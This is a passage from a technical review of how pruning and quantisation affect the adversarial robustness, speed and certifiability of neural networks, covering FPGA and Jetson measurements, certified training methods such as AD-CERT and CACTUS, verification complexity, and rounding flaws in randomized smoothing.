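Three networks were trained with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and then pruned one channel at a time. For each channel, the program estimates how much latency, arithmetic or chip space its removal would save, and divides this by a measure of how much the network relies on it. It removes the channel with the highest ratio, then remeasures robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. Pruning stops when robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value, for example from 75.7% to below 71.9%. The pruned network then gets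 ten epochs of adversarial training, followed by post-training quantisation to 8 bits.

The table shows robust accuracy for the original 32-bit network and the fully compressed one. The FPGA ran only 8-bit networks, so its time and energy figures compare a network that was only quantised with one that was also pruned.

| Network and images | Robust accuracy | Size | FPGA time per image | FPGA energy per image |
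|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, vehicles | 75.7% → 73.8% | 1.96 → 0.54 MB | 1.08 → 0.44 ms | 29 → 12 mJ |
| AlexNet, vehicles | 75.4% → 73.1% | 228 → 12.5 MB | 0.98 → 0.22 ms | 25 → 6 mJ |
| Two-Stream, vehicles | 83.8% → 82.5% | 1.01 → 0.18 MB | 0.43 → 0.29 ms | 11 → 7 mJ |
| Attn-CNN, ships | 42.4% → 40.7% | 1.96 → 0.66 MB | 1.08 → 0.58 ms | 29 → 15 mJ |
| AlexNet, ships | 39.0% → 39.0% | 228 → 17.9 MB | 0.98 → 0.20 ms | 25 → 5 mJ |
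| Two-Stream, ships | 41.8% → 41.3% | 1.01 → 0.24 MB | 0.43 → 0.27 ms | 11 → 7 mJ |

Pruning saved so much time because the FPGA's circuits were rebuilt to match each pruned network. On a GPU, pruning saved almost no time. It removed two thirds of AlexNet's arithmetic on the vehicle images, but the 8-bit version's GPU time fell only from 0.405 to 0.395 ms. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to GPU software handling the irregular channel counts left by pruning inefficiently.

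The paper's headline figures are much larger, with up to 68 times lower latency than a CPU and 6.4 times lower than a GPU, but they compare a compressed network on the FPGA with an uncompressed one on the other processors. When both ran the same compressed network, the FPGA ranged from 3% slower than the GPU to 2.4 times faster, and used two to five times less energy. The energy comparison is also uneven, because the GPU figures come from the card's power sensor and the FPGA figures from a design tool made by the chip's manufacturer.

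These tests ran on a large FPGA card, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues also used a smaller board, the ZCU104, with resources similar to those of chips built for use in space. On that board, pruning Attn-CNN for latency cut its running time from 17.4 to 3.3 ms and lowered its robust accuracy from 75.7% to 70.8%. Pruning it to reduce arithmetic instead gave a running time of 5.0 ms and a robust accuracy of 73.8%, so the latency-pruned version was 1.7 ms faster but three percentage points less accurate under attack.

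The robustness figures need stronger tests, because the study attacked quantised networks without using AutoAttack or any of the checks for false robustness. The ship results are also hard to interpret because some classes are much more common than others. A network that mostly guesses the common classes could score well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes.

### Measurements on small computers

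The two brain-signal studies found that 8-bit networks can be slower than higher-precision ones on a Jetson Orin Nano. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique found that EEGNet took 2.09 times as long with 8 bits as with 32, while ShallowConvNet became 26% faster and used 21% less power. ShallowConvNet ran its main calculations in 8 bits, but EEGNet still needed 32 bits for one layer, so the program had to keep converting numbers between formats. In *ORBITAL*, 8-bit networks used about twice as much time and energy as 16-bit ones.

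*ORBITAL* also tested how much structured pruning reduces robustness. Rehman and Shafique counted an input as robust only if the network classified it correctly without an attack and under four strong attacks. The original EEGNet scored 21.3%, and fine-tuning it with TRADES raised the score to 24.7%. A version with 26% fewer weights scored 23.1% after the same fine-tuning, so pruning probably lowered the score by about 1.6 points. With half the weights removed, the score was 19.7%, five points below the fine-tuned full-size network.

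In *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked whether these losses add up when a developer combines methods. They applied quantisation, pruning and clustering (making groups of weights share one value) to networks meant for devices such as microcontrollers, and used FGSM and PGD for both training and testing. The methods generally reduced robustness, but combining them was no worse than using them individually. The radar results are similar, since quantising the pruned networks changed their robust accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction.

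An attacker can also target running time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, studied altered images that overload the last stage of an object detector. On a Jetson Orin NX, such an attack slowed a detector to 13 frames a second, or 77 ms a frame, which would miss every deadline in the illustrative 50 ms controller. Adversarial training brought the detector back to 43 frames a second, or about 23 ms a frame. A compressed network that meets its deadline on ordinary images should therefore be timed on adversarial ones too.

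### Compressed policies

Evidence on compressed robust policies is thin. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, describe the relationship between pruning and robustness in reinforcement learning as largely unexplored. They prove a limit on how much total reward an attacker can take from a policy by altering its observations:

lost reward ≤ C × L × ε

C depends on the task and on how random the policy's actions are. L is the product of one factor per layer, each based on the sizes of that layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero can never increase L, so pruning can only tighten the limit.

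The title claims more than this proves, because lowering the upper limit on the damage does not necessarily lower the damage itself. Suppose a network passes a positive input x through two neurons and outputs 4x − 3x. The output is x, so changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1. Pruning the smaller weight leaves 4x, so the same input change now changes the output by 0.4. The network has become four times as sensitive, even though L has fallen from 7.1 to 5.7.

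The limit is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting that makes later rewards count less, C includes a factor of about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for one step. The total discounted reward cannot fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the limit is informative only for a network whose output barely changes with its input.

Pedley and colleagues pruned policies during training for three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah). Moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the reward earned without an attack. However, the pruning removed individual weights, which would not necessarily make a policy run faster on a real robot.

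*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) quantises a policy's observations instead of its weights. This makes nearby observations identical, so many small alterations have no effect. The method takes little computation and works alongside adversarial training. However, rounding the input can block gradients just as rounding activations does, so the method needs the same checks for false robustness. For robot vision, *Recti-Q* (2026) studies quantised networks under natural changes in the images rather than deliberate attacks. Nobody seems to have published latency, energy and accuracy under attack for a compressed, adversarially trained policy on a real robot.

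### Savings and losses compared

The table compares each compressed network with its closest uncompressed equivalent. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy under attack. The attacks and datasets differ between rows, so the table does not rank the networks.

| Source | Method | Saving | Robustness lost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | Structured pruning of 8-bit AlexNet, vehicles | 78% of time, 76% of energy | 1.6 | Large FPGA card |
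| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | Structured pruning of 8-bit Attn-CNN for latency, vehicles | 81% of time | 5.0 | ZCU104, a smaller FPGA |
| Rehman and Shafique, *ORBITAL* | Structured pruning of EEGNet, 26% of weights | 1% of time, 5% of energy | 1.6 | Jetson Orin Nano |
| Rehman and Shafique, *ORBITAL* | Structured pruning of EEGNet, 52% of weights | 8% of time, 16% of energy | 5.0 | Jetson Orin Nano |
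| Rehman and Shafique, *AERIAL* | 8-bit EEGNet, no adversarial training | None; time doubled | 0.3 | Jetson Orin Nano |
| Rehman and Shafique, *AERIAL* | 8-bit ShallowConvNet, no adversarial training | 26% of time, about 42% of energy | 0.3 | Jetson Orin Nano |
| Thorsteinsson and colleagues | Adversarial fine-tuning of an 8-bit WideResNet | About 90% of adversarial training time | None, against a weak baseline | Titan RTX, a desktop GPU |
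| Sehwag and colleagues | Unstructured pruning of VGG-16, 99% of weights | Up to 99% of weights; time not reported | 10.2 | None |
| Pedley and colleagues | Unstructured pruning of control policies | Fewer weights | None at moderate pruning; up to 25% gained | Simulation only |

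## Can a network be trained or compressed so that certifying it is quicker?

The time a proof takes depends on the network as well as the verifier, so a developer can train a network to be easier to verify. This has cut average verification times from minutes to seconds, usually with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Compression is less dependable, because pruning can make a proof easier or harder, and a proof about the original network no longer applies once the network is quantised.

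### Training on bounds instead of attacks

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst alteration an attack finds, which may be milder than the true worst case. Certified training uses interval bounds instead, to limit every class score over the whole permitted region. It then assumes the worst combination of scores:

loss = ln( 1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l) )

Here l is the lower limit on the correct class's score, and uᵢ is the upper limit on the score of wrong class i.

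Suppose a network gives an unaltered picture a score of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", for a loss of 0.31. An attack changes the scores to 1.8 and 1.3, which raises the loss to 0.47. If the bounds guarantee only that "cat" stays at or above 1 and "dog" at or below 2, the certified loss is 1.31. The true worst-case loss is between 0.47 and 1.31. Training on the certified loss pushes the network towards weights for which even loose bounds can prove robustness.

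Training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results than training with looser ones, such as interval bounds. According to earlier research cited by Melis and colleagues, this is because tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise. Interval bounds alone restrict the network too much, so recent methods combine them with attacks. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around an adversarial example instead of over the whole region. MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum of the loss under attack and the interval loss.

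AD-CERT, the method Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces the loss under attack with distillation from an adversarially trained teacher of the same size. The interval loss gets half the total weight at the larger perturbation bounds but 1% or less at the smaller ones. In a test on Tiny-ImageNet, lowering this weight at first raised the share of images the verifier could certify, but lowering it further made that share collapse.

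The table gives the time for one training step. T is the time for an ordinary step, F is the time for a forward pass through the teacher, and M is the number of attack steps. The last two columns give the same times in the units used earlier, in which an ordinary step takes 3 units.

| Method | Cost per batch | Units, M = 1 | Units, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | T | 3 | 3 |
| Interval bounds only (IBP) | 2T | 6 | 6 |
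| PGD training | (M + 1)T | 6 | 33 |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 9 | 36 |
| AD-CERT | (M + 2)T + F | 10 | 37 |

These formulas count each attack step as a full training step, so PGD comes to 33 units here, compared with 23 by the earlier count. The TAPS method can take far more compute because it attacks the last part of the network separately for each class. If that part were a fifth of the network, a training step with ten attack rounds would take about 24T with 10 classes and 442T with 200.

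AD-CERT used one attack step in three of its five settings, so a training step there takes less computation than one with ten-round PGD. However, it trained for 160 to 240 epochs on CIFAR-10, and it needs a teacher that has already been trained. The next table shows its results with a seven-layer network on part of an A100 GPU. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

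| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy, teacher → student | Certified accuracy | Training | Certifying the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% → 99.3% | 98.5% | 3.3 h | 13 min |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% → 98.9% | 94.0% | 1.1 h | 14.8 h |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% → 79.2% | 65.1% | 7.4 h | 72.5 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% → 53.7% | 35.8% | 4.4 h | 9.9 h |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% → 40.1% | 28.2% | 24.9 h | 42.8 h |

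In four of the five settings, certifying the test set took longer than training the network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certification took an average of about 26 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images, even though the network had been trained to be certifiable.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 percentage points lower than the teacher's. The gap is smaller under AutoAttack, where the student scores 36.7% and the teacher 42.0%. The verifier certified 35.8% of images as robust, which is nearly every image that the attack failed to break.

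Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero because the verifier failed on the first ten images for each. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true certified accuracy of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, tested more images and found that certified accuracy depends on the network. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they certified 36.7% of images for a small adversarially trained network and 0.2% for one with 17 million weights.

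Combining attacks with interval bounds has greatly improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds alone gave 67.5% ordinary and 56.0% certified accuracy, 12 and 9 points below AD-CERT. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only half a point above that of the best earlier method, CC-DIST, which had higher ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, a special architecture called SORTNET still does better than all of these methods, with 40.4% certified accuracy.

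### Leaving fewer neurons undecided

Because each undecided neuron can double a verifier's work, several training methods are designed to leave fewer of them. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) adds a term to the training loss that favors neurons whose lower and upper input limits have the same sign, since these stay on or stay off throughout the region. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gain from setting many weights to zero.

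The method has to compute limits on every neuron's value during training, and it works best at the ε used to compute them. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids computing limits. It uses a PGD-style search for the nearby input that most disturbs the neurons' on-off pattern, then trains the network to reduce the disturbance. A count of switched neurons has no useful gradient, so the training instead uses the cosine of the angle between the neuron values at the original and nearby inputs. If a layer's values go from (2, −1) to (1, −0.5), no neuron has switched and the cosine is 1. If they go to (1, 0.5), the second neuron has switched on and the cosine falls to 0.6.

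The table shows results for an MNIST network with 1.9 million weights, trained with each method at ε = 0.3. The verifier had 120 seconds per image.

| Training method | Neurons decided, ε = 0.1 | Images proved | Mean time | Neurons decided, ε = 0.2 | Images proved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 69.3% | 87.8% | 19.0 s | 10.0% | 0.2% | 113.0 s |
| TRADES | 78.4% | 94.5% | 9.2 s | 17.2% | 2.3% | 111.8 s |
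| ReLU stability | 48.4% | 86.0% | 20.6 s | 4.3% | 1.5% | 113.1 s |
| Neuron consistency | 92.1% | 96.6% | 4.0 s | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68.4 s |

At ε = 0.1, verification with neuron consistency was about five times as fast as with ReLU stability but only 2.3 times as fast as with TRADES. The ReLU stability baseline looks weak, since it left more neurons undecided than methods not designed to reduce that number. At ε = 0.3, the verifier proved nothing for any of the four networks, although neuron consistency left 52.5% of neurons decided and the other methods left almost none.

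Neuron consistency worked much better when Liu and colleagues combined it with PGD training. At ε = 0.2, the combination raised the share of images proved robust from 0.2% to 83.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 points. On two smaller networks, it lowered ordinary accuracy by four to six points.

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces some ReLUs with linear functions with learned slopes and intercepts. These functions have no on-off state, so the verifier never has to split them into cases or enclose them between two other lines. This made complete verification possible for adversarially trained networks with 17 million weights.

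Chen and colleagues replaced neurons that were often undecided and had little effect on the output. Han and Kim instead look for undecided neurons with a wide range and a large weight into the next layer, because these loosen the final bounds most. They also add a "slope loss" that pushes the remaining neurons towards being always on or always off. The table compares these methods with certified training on the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

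| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Neurons undecided | Mean verification time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.1% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 134 s | – |
| Original grafting | 73.5% | 48.1% | 5.4% | 52 s | – |
| Han and Kim's grafting | 73.2% | 51.6% | 5.1% | 29 s | 39 min |
| The same with slope loss | 71.1% | 52.0% | 3.8% | 14 s | – |
| Interval bounds only | 61.5% | 49.5% | 1.5% | 4 s | 77 min |
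| MTL-IBP | 71.5% | 57.0% | 7.4% | 17 s | 183 min |

Grafting trains faster than MTL-IBP but certifies fewer images. The gap in training time may be smaller than it looks, because grafting starts from an adversarially trained network, and its 39 minutes may not include that earlier training. The number of undecided neurons is not enough to predict how many images can be certified or how quickly. MTL-IBP left more undecided neurons than grafting did, yet the verifier certified more images in less time.

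Most of each mean time again comes from images that reached the time limit, here 300 seconds. For the adversarially trained network, about 42% of the images that survived an attack remained unproved, which would account for roughly 125 seconds of the 134-second mean. Grafting therefore helped mainly by allowing proofs to finish on images that had previously timed out.

On the network with 17 million weights, Han and Kim's full method raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 51.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.6% to 68.9%. On MNIST, the method also did worse than the original grafting.

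### When does pruning help a verifier?

Pruning a whole neuron is the same as grafting a flat line at zero. This leaves the verifier one fewer neuron to split if the pruned neuron was undecided, but doesn't change the number of splits if it was always on or always off.

Removing single weights has a less predictable effect. It narrows the range of a neuron's input, because each weight adds to the uncertainty, but it can shift the range so that it crosses zero. Suppose a neuron adds x₁ and 0.5x₂, where x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1. The total is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the neuron is always on. Pruning the smaller weight leaves only x₁, which can be positive or negative, so the neuron becomes undecided even though the width of its input range falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

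Sparse weights can still help a lot by making proofs easier rather than arithmetic faster. Xiao and colleagues found that training for sparsity alone made some intractable verification problems tractable.

What is pruned also matters. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Removing 70% of a SABR-trained network by deleting the filters with the smallest weights cut certified accuracy from 35.1% to 22.4%. With HYDRA, which uses the attack to choose what to remove, certified accuracy fell from 29.1% to 26.3%. With NRSLoss, which favours decided neurons, it stayed at about 30.5%.

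### Why a proof does not carry over to a quantised network

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but quantisation changes both the weights and the results of each layer. Suppose a network's margin is 0.64x − 0.50, and x is 1 but an attacker can change it to anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The lowest margin is 0.012, so the network is robust. Rounding each number to the nearest tenth gives 0.6x − 0.5. The margin at x = 1 is still positive, so the quantised network classifies the original input correctly. At x = 0.8 the margin is −0.02, which makes that input an adversarial example, although the proof for the original network had ruled it out.

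*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites earlier work that found such disagreements in networks used in practice. Even ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can cause them. The paper also cites Jia and Rinard, who found adversarial examples for the 32-bit version of a network that a verifier had proved robust under exact arithmetic.

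A developer therefore needs a proof about the quantised network itself, which is harder to get with standard tools. An exact ReLU has two straight pieces, but an 8-bit one has up to 256 flat steps. Methods that rely on straight lines lose most of their advantage, so Henzinger and colleagues translated the network's arithmetic into logical conditions on individual bits and gave these to a solver.

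On a 6-bit MNIST network with about 53,000 weights, the new method solved all 99 instances at the smallest of four perturbation bounds, compared with 92 for the best earlier method. At the largest bound, it solved 54 and the earlier method solved one. The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, counting only instances that finished. Most of the improvement came from first computing interval bounds, which let the program discard cases that could never occur.

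### Are quantised networks harder to verify in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are harder than any in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Verifying an exact ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Many readers therefore concluded that quantisation makes verification fundamentally harder.

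In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (May 2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed that this is a misreading. Verifying a quantised network is still NP-complete for ordinary robustness properties, which only compare scores and limit inputs. A counterexample is a single input with a fixed number of bits, which a program can check by running the network once.

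The higher difficulty arises only when two unusual conditions both hold. The property must refer to individual bits, and the problem must supply a full-precision network along with the number of bits to round it to. The bit count "1,000,000" takes only a few characters to write, but each number in the rounded network is then a million bits long. An existing 8-bit network does not have this problem, and Alsmann and colleagues proved that verifying it is NP-complete even for properties about individual bits.

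These results suggest that certification is slow because of the available methods rather than a fundamental barrier, but they do not make current tools faster.

### Networks with one-bit weights

Extreme quantisation can make exact verification easier. In a binarised network, every weight and every neuron's output is either +1 or −1. Multiplying two such numbers gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so a neuron only has to count how many inputs agree with their weights. For example, a neuron with nine inputs and a threshold of zero outputs +1 when at least five inputs agree. Logic solvers handle such conditions well, and there is no rounding because the sums are whole numbers.

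*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia, 2020) presents a solver for these counting conditions and trains networks with few connections and low thresholds to suit it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, verifying these networks was hundreds to thousands of times faster than verifying real-valued networks with the same architecture. The share of images proved robust was similar in most cases.

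Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) verified a binarised aircraft collision-avoidance controller in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*. They suggest that faster verification may justify the difficulty of training binarised networks, which tend to be slightly less accurate. The controller has only a few inputs, so this is limited evidence about policies that use a camera.

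Binarised networks also make it easier to check the verifier. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method whose results come with proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs can help catch wrong results, which verifiers have repeatedly produced in the annual competitions.

### When rounding makes a smoothing certificate false

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it can certify a quantised network directly. But its formula assumes that the program adds noise to the input in exact arithmetic. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) built a classifier that exploits the rounding error. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around an input of about 0.82, although the classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is inside that radius.

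Rounding can reveal which input the noise was added to. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds noise to 0.824 and the total is close to zero, the total can have only three decimal places, such as 0.001, so a value of 0.00123 must have come from another input. The classifier subtracts 0.824 from the noisy value, adds it back, and checks whether the result has changed. When the input is 0.824, the noisy value passes this check essentially every time, so the vote is unanimous and the certificate is large. When the input is 0, it passes only 46% of the time, so the other class wins.

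Voráček and Hein extended the idea to images. They built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use a similar classifier to pass a certification test if it knew the test images.

This is mainly a risk of cheating, since nobody would train such a classifier by accident. Voráček and Hein describe a version of smoothing whose certificates remain valid despite rounding, and it takes essentially no longer for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the standard version. It is probably still worth using on edge devices with 16-bit numbers, where rounding errors are about 10,000 times larger than with 32-bit numbers. Smoothing that uses only whole numbers also exists for embedded devices, but Voráček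 and Hein note that its certificates are approximate because the formula assumes continuous noise.

### CACTUS: training for compression and certification together

CACTUS, the method Xu and Singh published in June 2025, trains a network so that its compressed versions remain certifiable. It minimises

average over versions of [ λ × ordinary loss + (1 − λ) × certified loss ]

where λ sets the balance and SABR supplies the certified loss. For pruning, each batch uses the full network and one copy with between 25% and 75% of its weights removed. The program chooses the weights again for every batch as the network changes.

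Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation CACTUS searches for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then trains the network to withstand it. Rounding moves a weight by at most half the distance between adjacent quantisation levels, so a large enough search region includes the quantised network. But the search is approximate, so the compressed network still needs to be certified afterwards.

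Xu and Singh tested CACTUS on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows certified accuracy for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with separate CACTUS networks for pruning and quantisation.

| Version of the network | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 35.1% | 34.8% (pruning), 32.7% (quantisation) |
| 50% of individual weights removed | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| 70% of individual weights removed | 31.7% | 32.5% |
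| 70% removed as whole filters | 22.4% | 30.4% |
| 90% of weights removed | 18.7% | 22.3% |
| 99% of weights removed | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| 16-bit | 12.1% | 31.9% |
| 8-bit | 1.1% | 28.8% |

CACTUS hardly improves on SABR when 50% or 70% of individual weights are pruned, and the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. It helps much more when whole filters are removed, which is also the kind of pruning that can save time on an ordinary processor.

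The quantisation results look more dramatic but are harder to believe. Going from 32 to 16 bits normally has almost no effect on accuracy, yet here it cut SABR's ordinary accuracy from 52.4% to 45.4% and its certified accuracy by two thirds. With a ResNet-18 at 2/255, SABR certified 41.2% at 8 bits, only 3.6 points below CACTUS. The collapse in the table may come from how that network was quantised. A fairer comparison is with QA-IBP, a method designed for quantised networks, which certified 20.8% at 8 bits.

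These 8-bit certificates may not cover the program that would run on an 8-bit chip. Xu and Singh used α,β-CROWN, which normally assumes exact arithmetic. Unless they also modelled the rounding inside each layer, the proofs apply only to a network with rounded weights and exact calculations.

A developer benefits from knowing in advance which kind of compression the device needs, because the network trained for pruning certified only 21.6% when quantised to 8 bits. Training for both kinds at once gave 31.2% with 70% of the weights removed and 27.5% at 8 bits, close to the results of the specialised networks.

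Training with CACTUS took 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantisation, compared with 296 for SABR. Xu and Singh acknowledge that training can take up to 140% longer with larger sets of compressed versions. They also acknowledge that they tested only simple pruning and evenly spaced quantisation levels. For ResNet-18 and Tiny-ImageNet, they used an incomplete verifier because the complete one did not scale well. Their results show how many images remain certifiable after compression, but do not show whether each proof becomes faster.

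### Would a faster network be enough for the 50 ms controller?

For randomized smoothing, certification time is the number of noisy copies multiplied by the time for each pass. If compression makes the network three times faster and the number of copies stays the same, certification is also three times faster. In the illustrative controller, 10,000 copies would then take 167 ms instead of 500, which is still more than three control periods. The network would have to be ten times faster for the copies to fit into one period, and they would then fill all of it.

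The controller could instead use the extra speed to process 3,000 copies per period, up from 1,000. With the earlier error rate of 5% over a ten-minute drive, this raises the radius for a unanimous vote from 2.25σ to 2.64σ. For averaged action scores, it lowers the smallest lead that gives a certificate from 0.077 to 0.045. These gains are useful, but a threefold speed-up is optimistic for a GPU, where pruning often saves almost no time.

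A small loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit. If compression lowered the winning class's true share of the vote from 99% to 97%, the largest certifiable radius would fall from 2.33σ to 1.88σ, however many copies the network classified. The developer therefore has to measure the compressed network's vote shares as well as its speed.

Certified training can save more time, because a network trained on interval bounds may need only those bounds to be certified. CAROL already trains policies this way, and computing the bounds would take only about 0.1 ms in the controller. To certify single actions, a developer would need to know how often interval bounds alone are enough. The AD-CERT results don't show this, because their certified accuracy counts both images that passed the interval check and images that needed up to 1,000 seconds of branch and bound.
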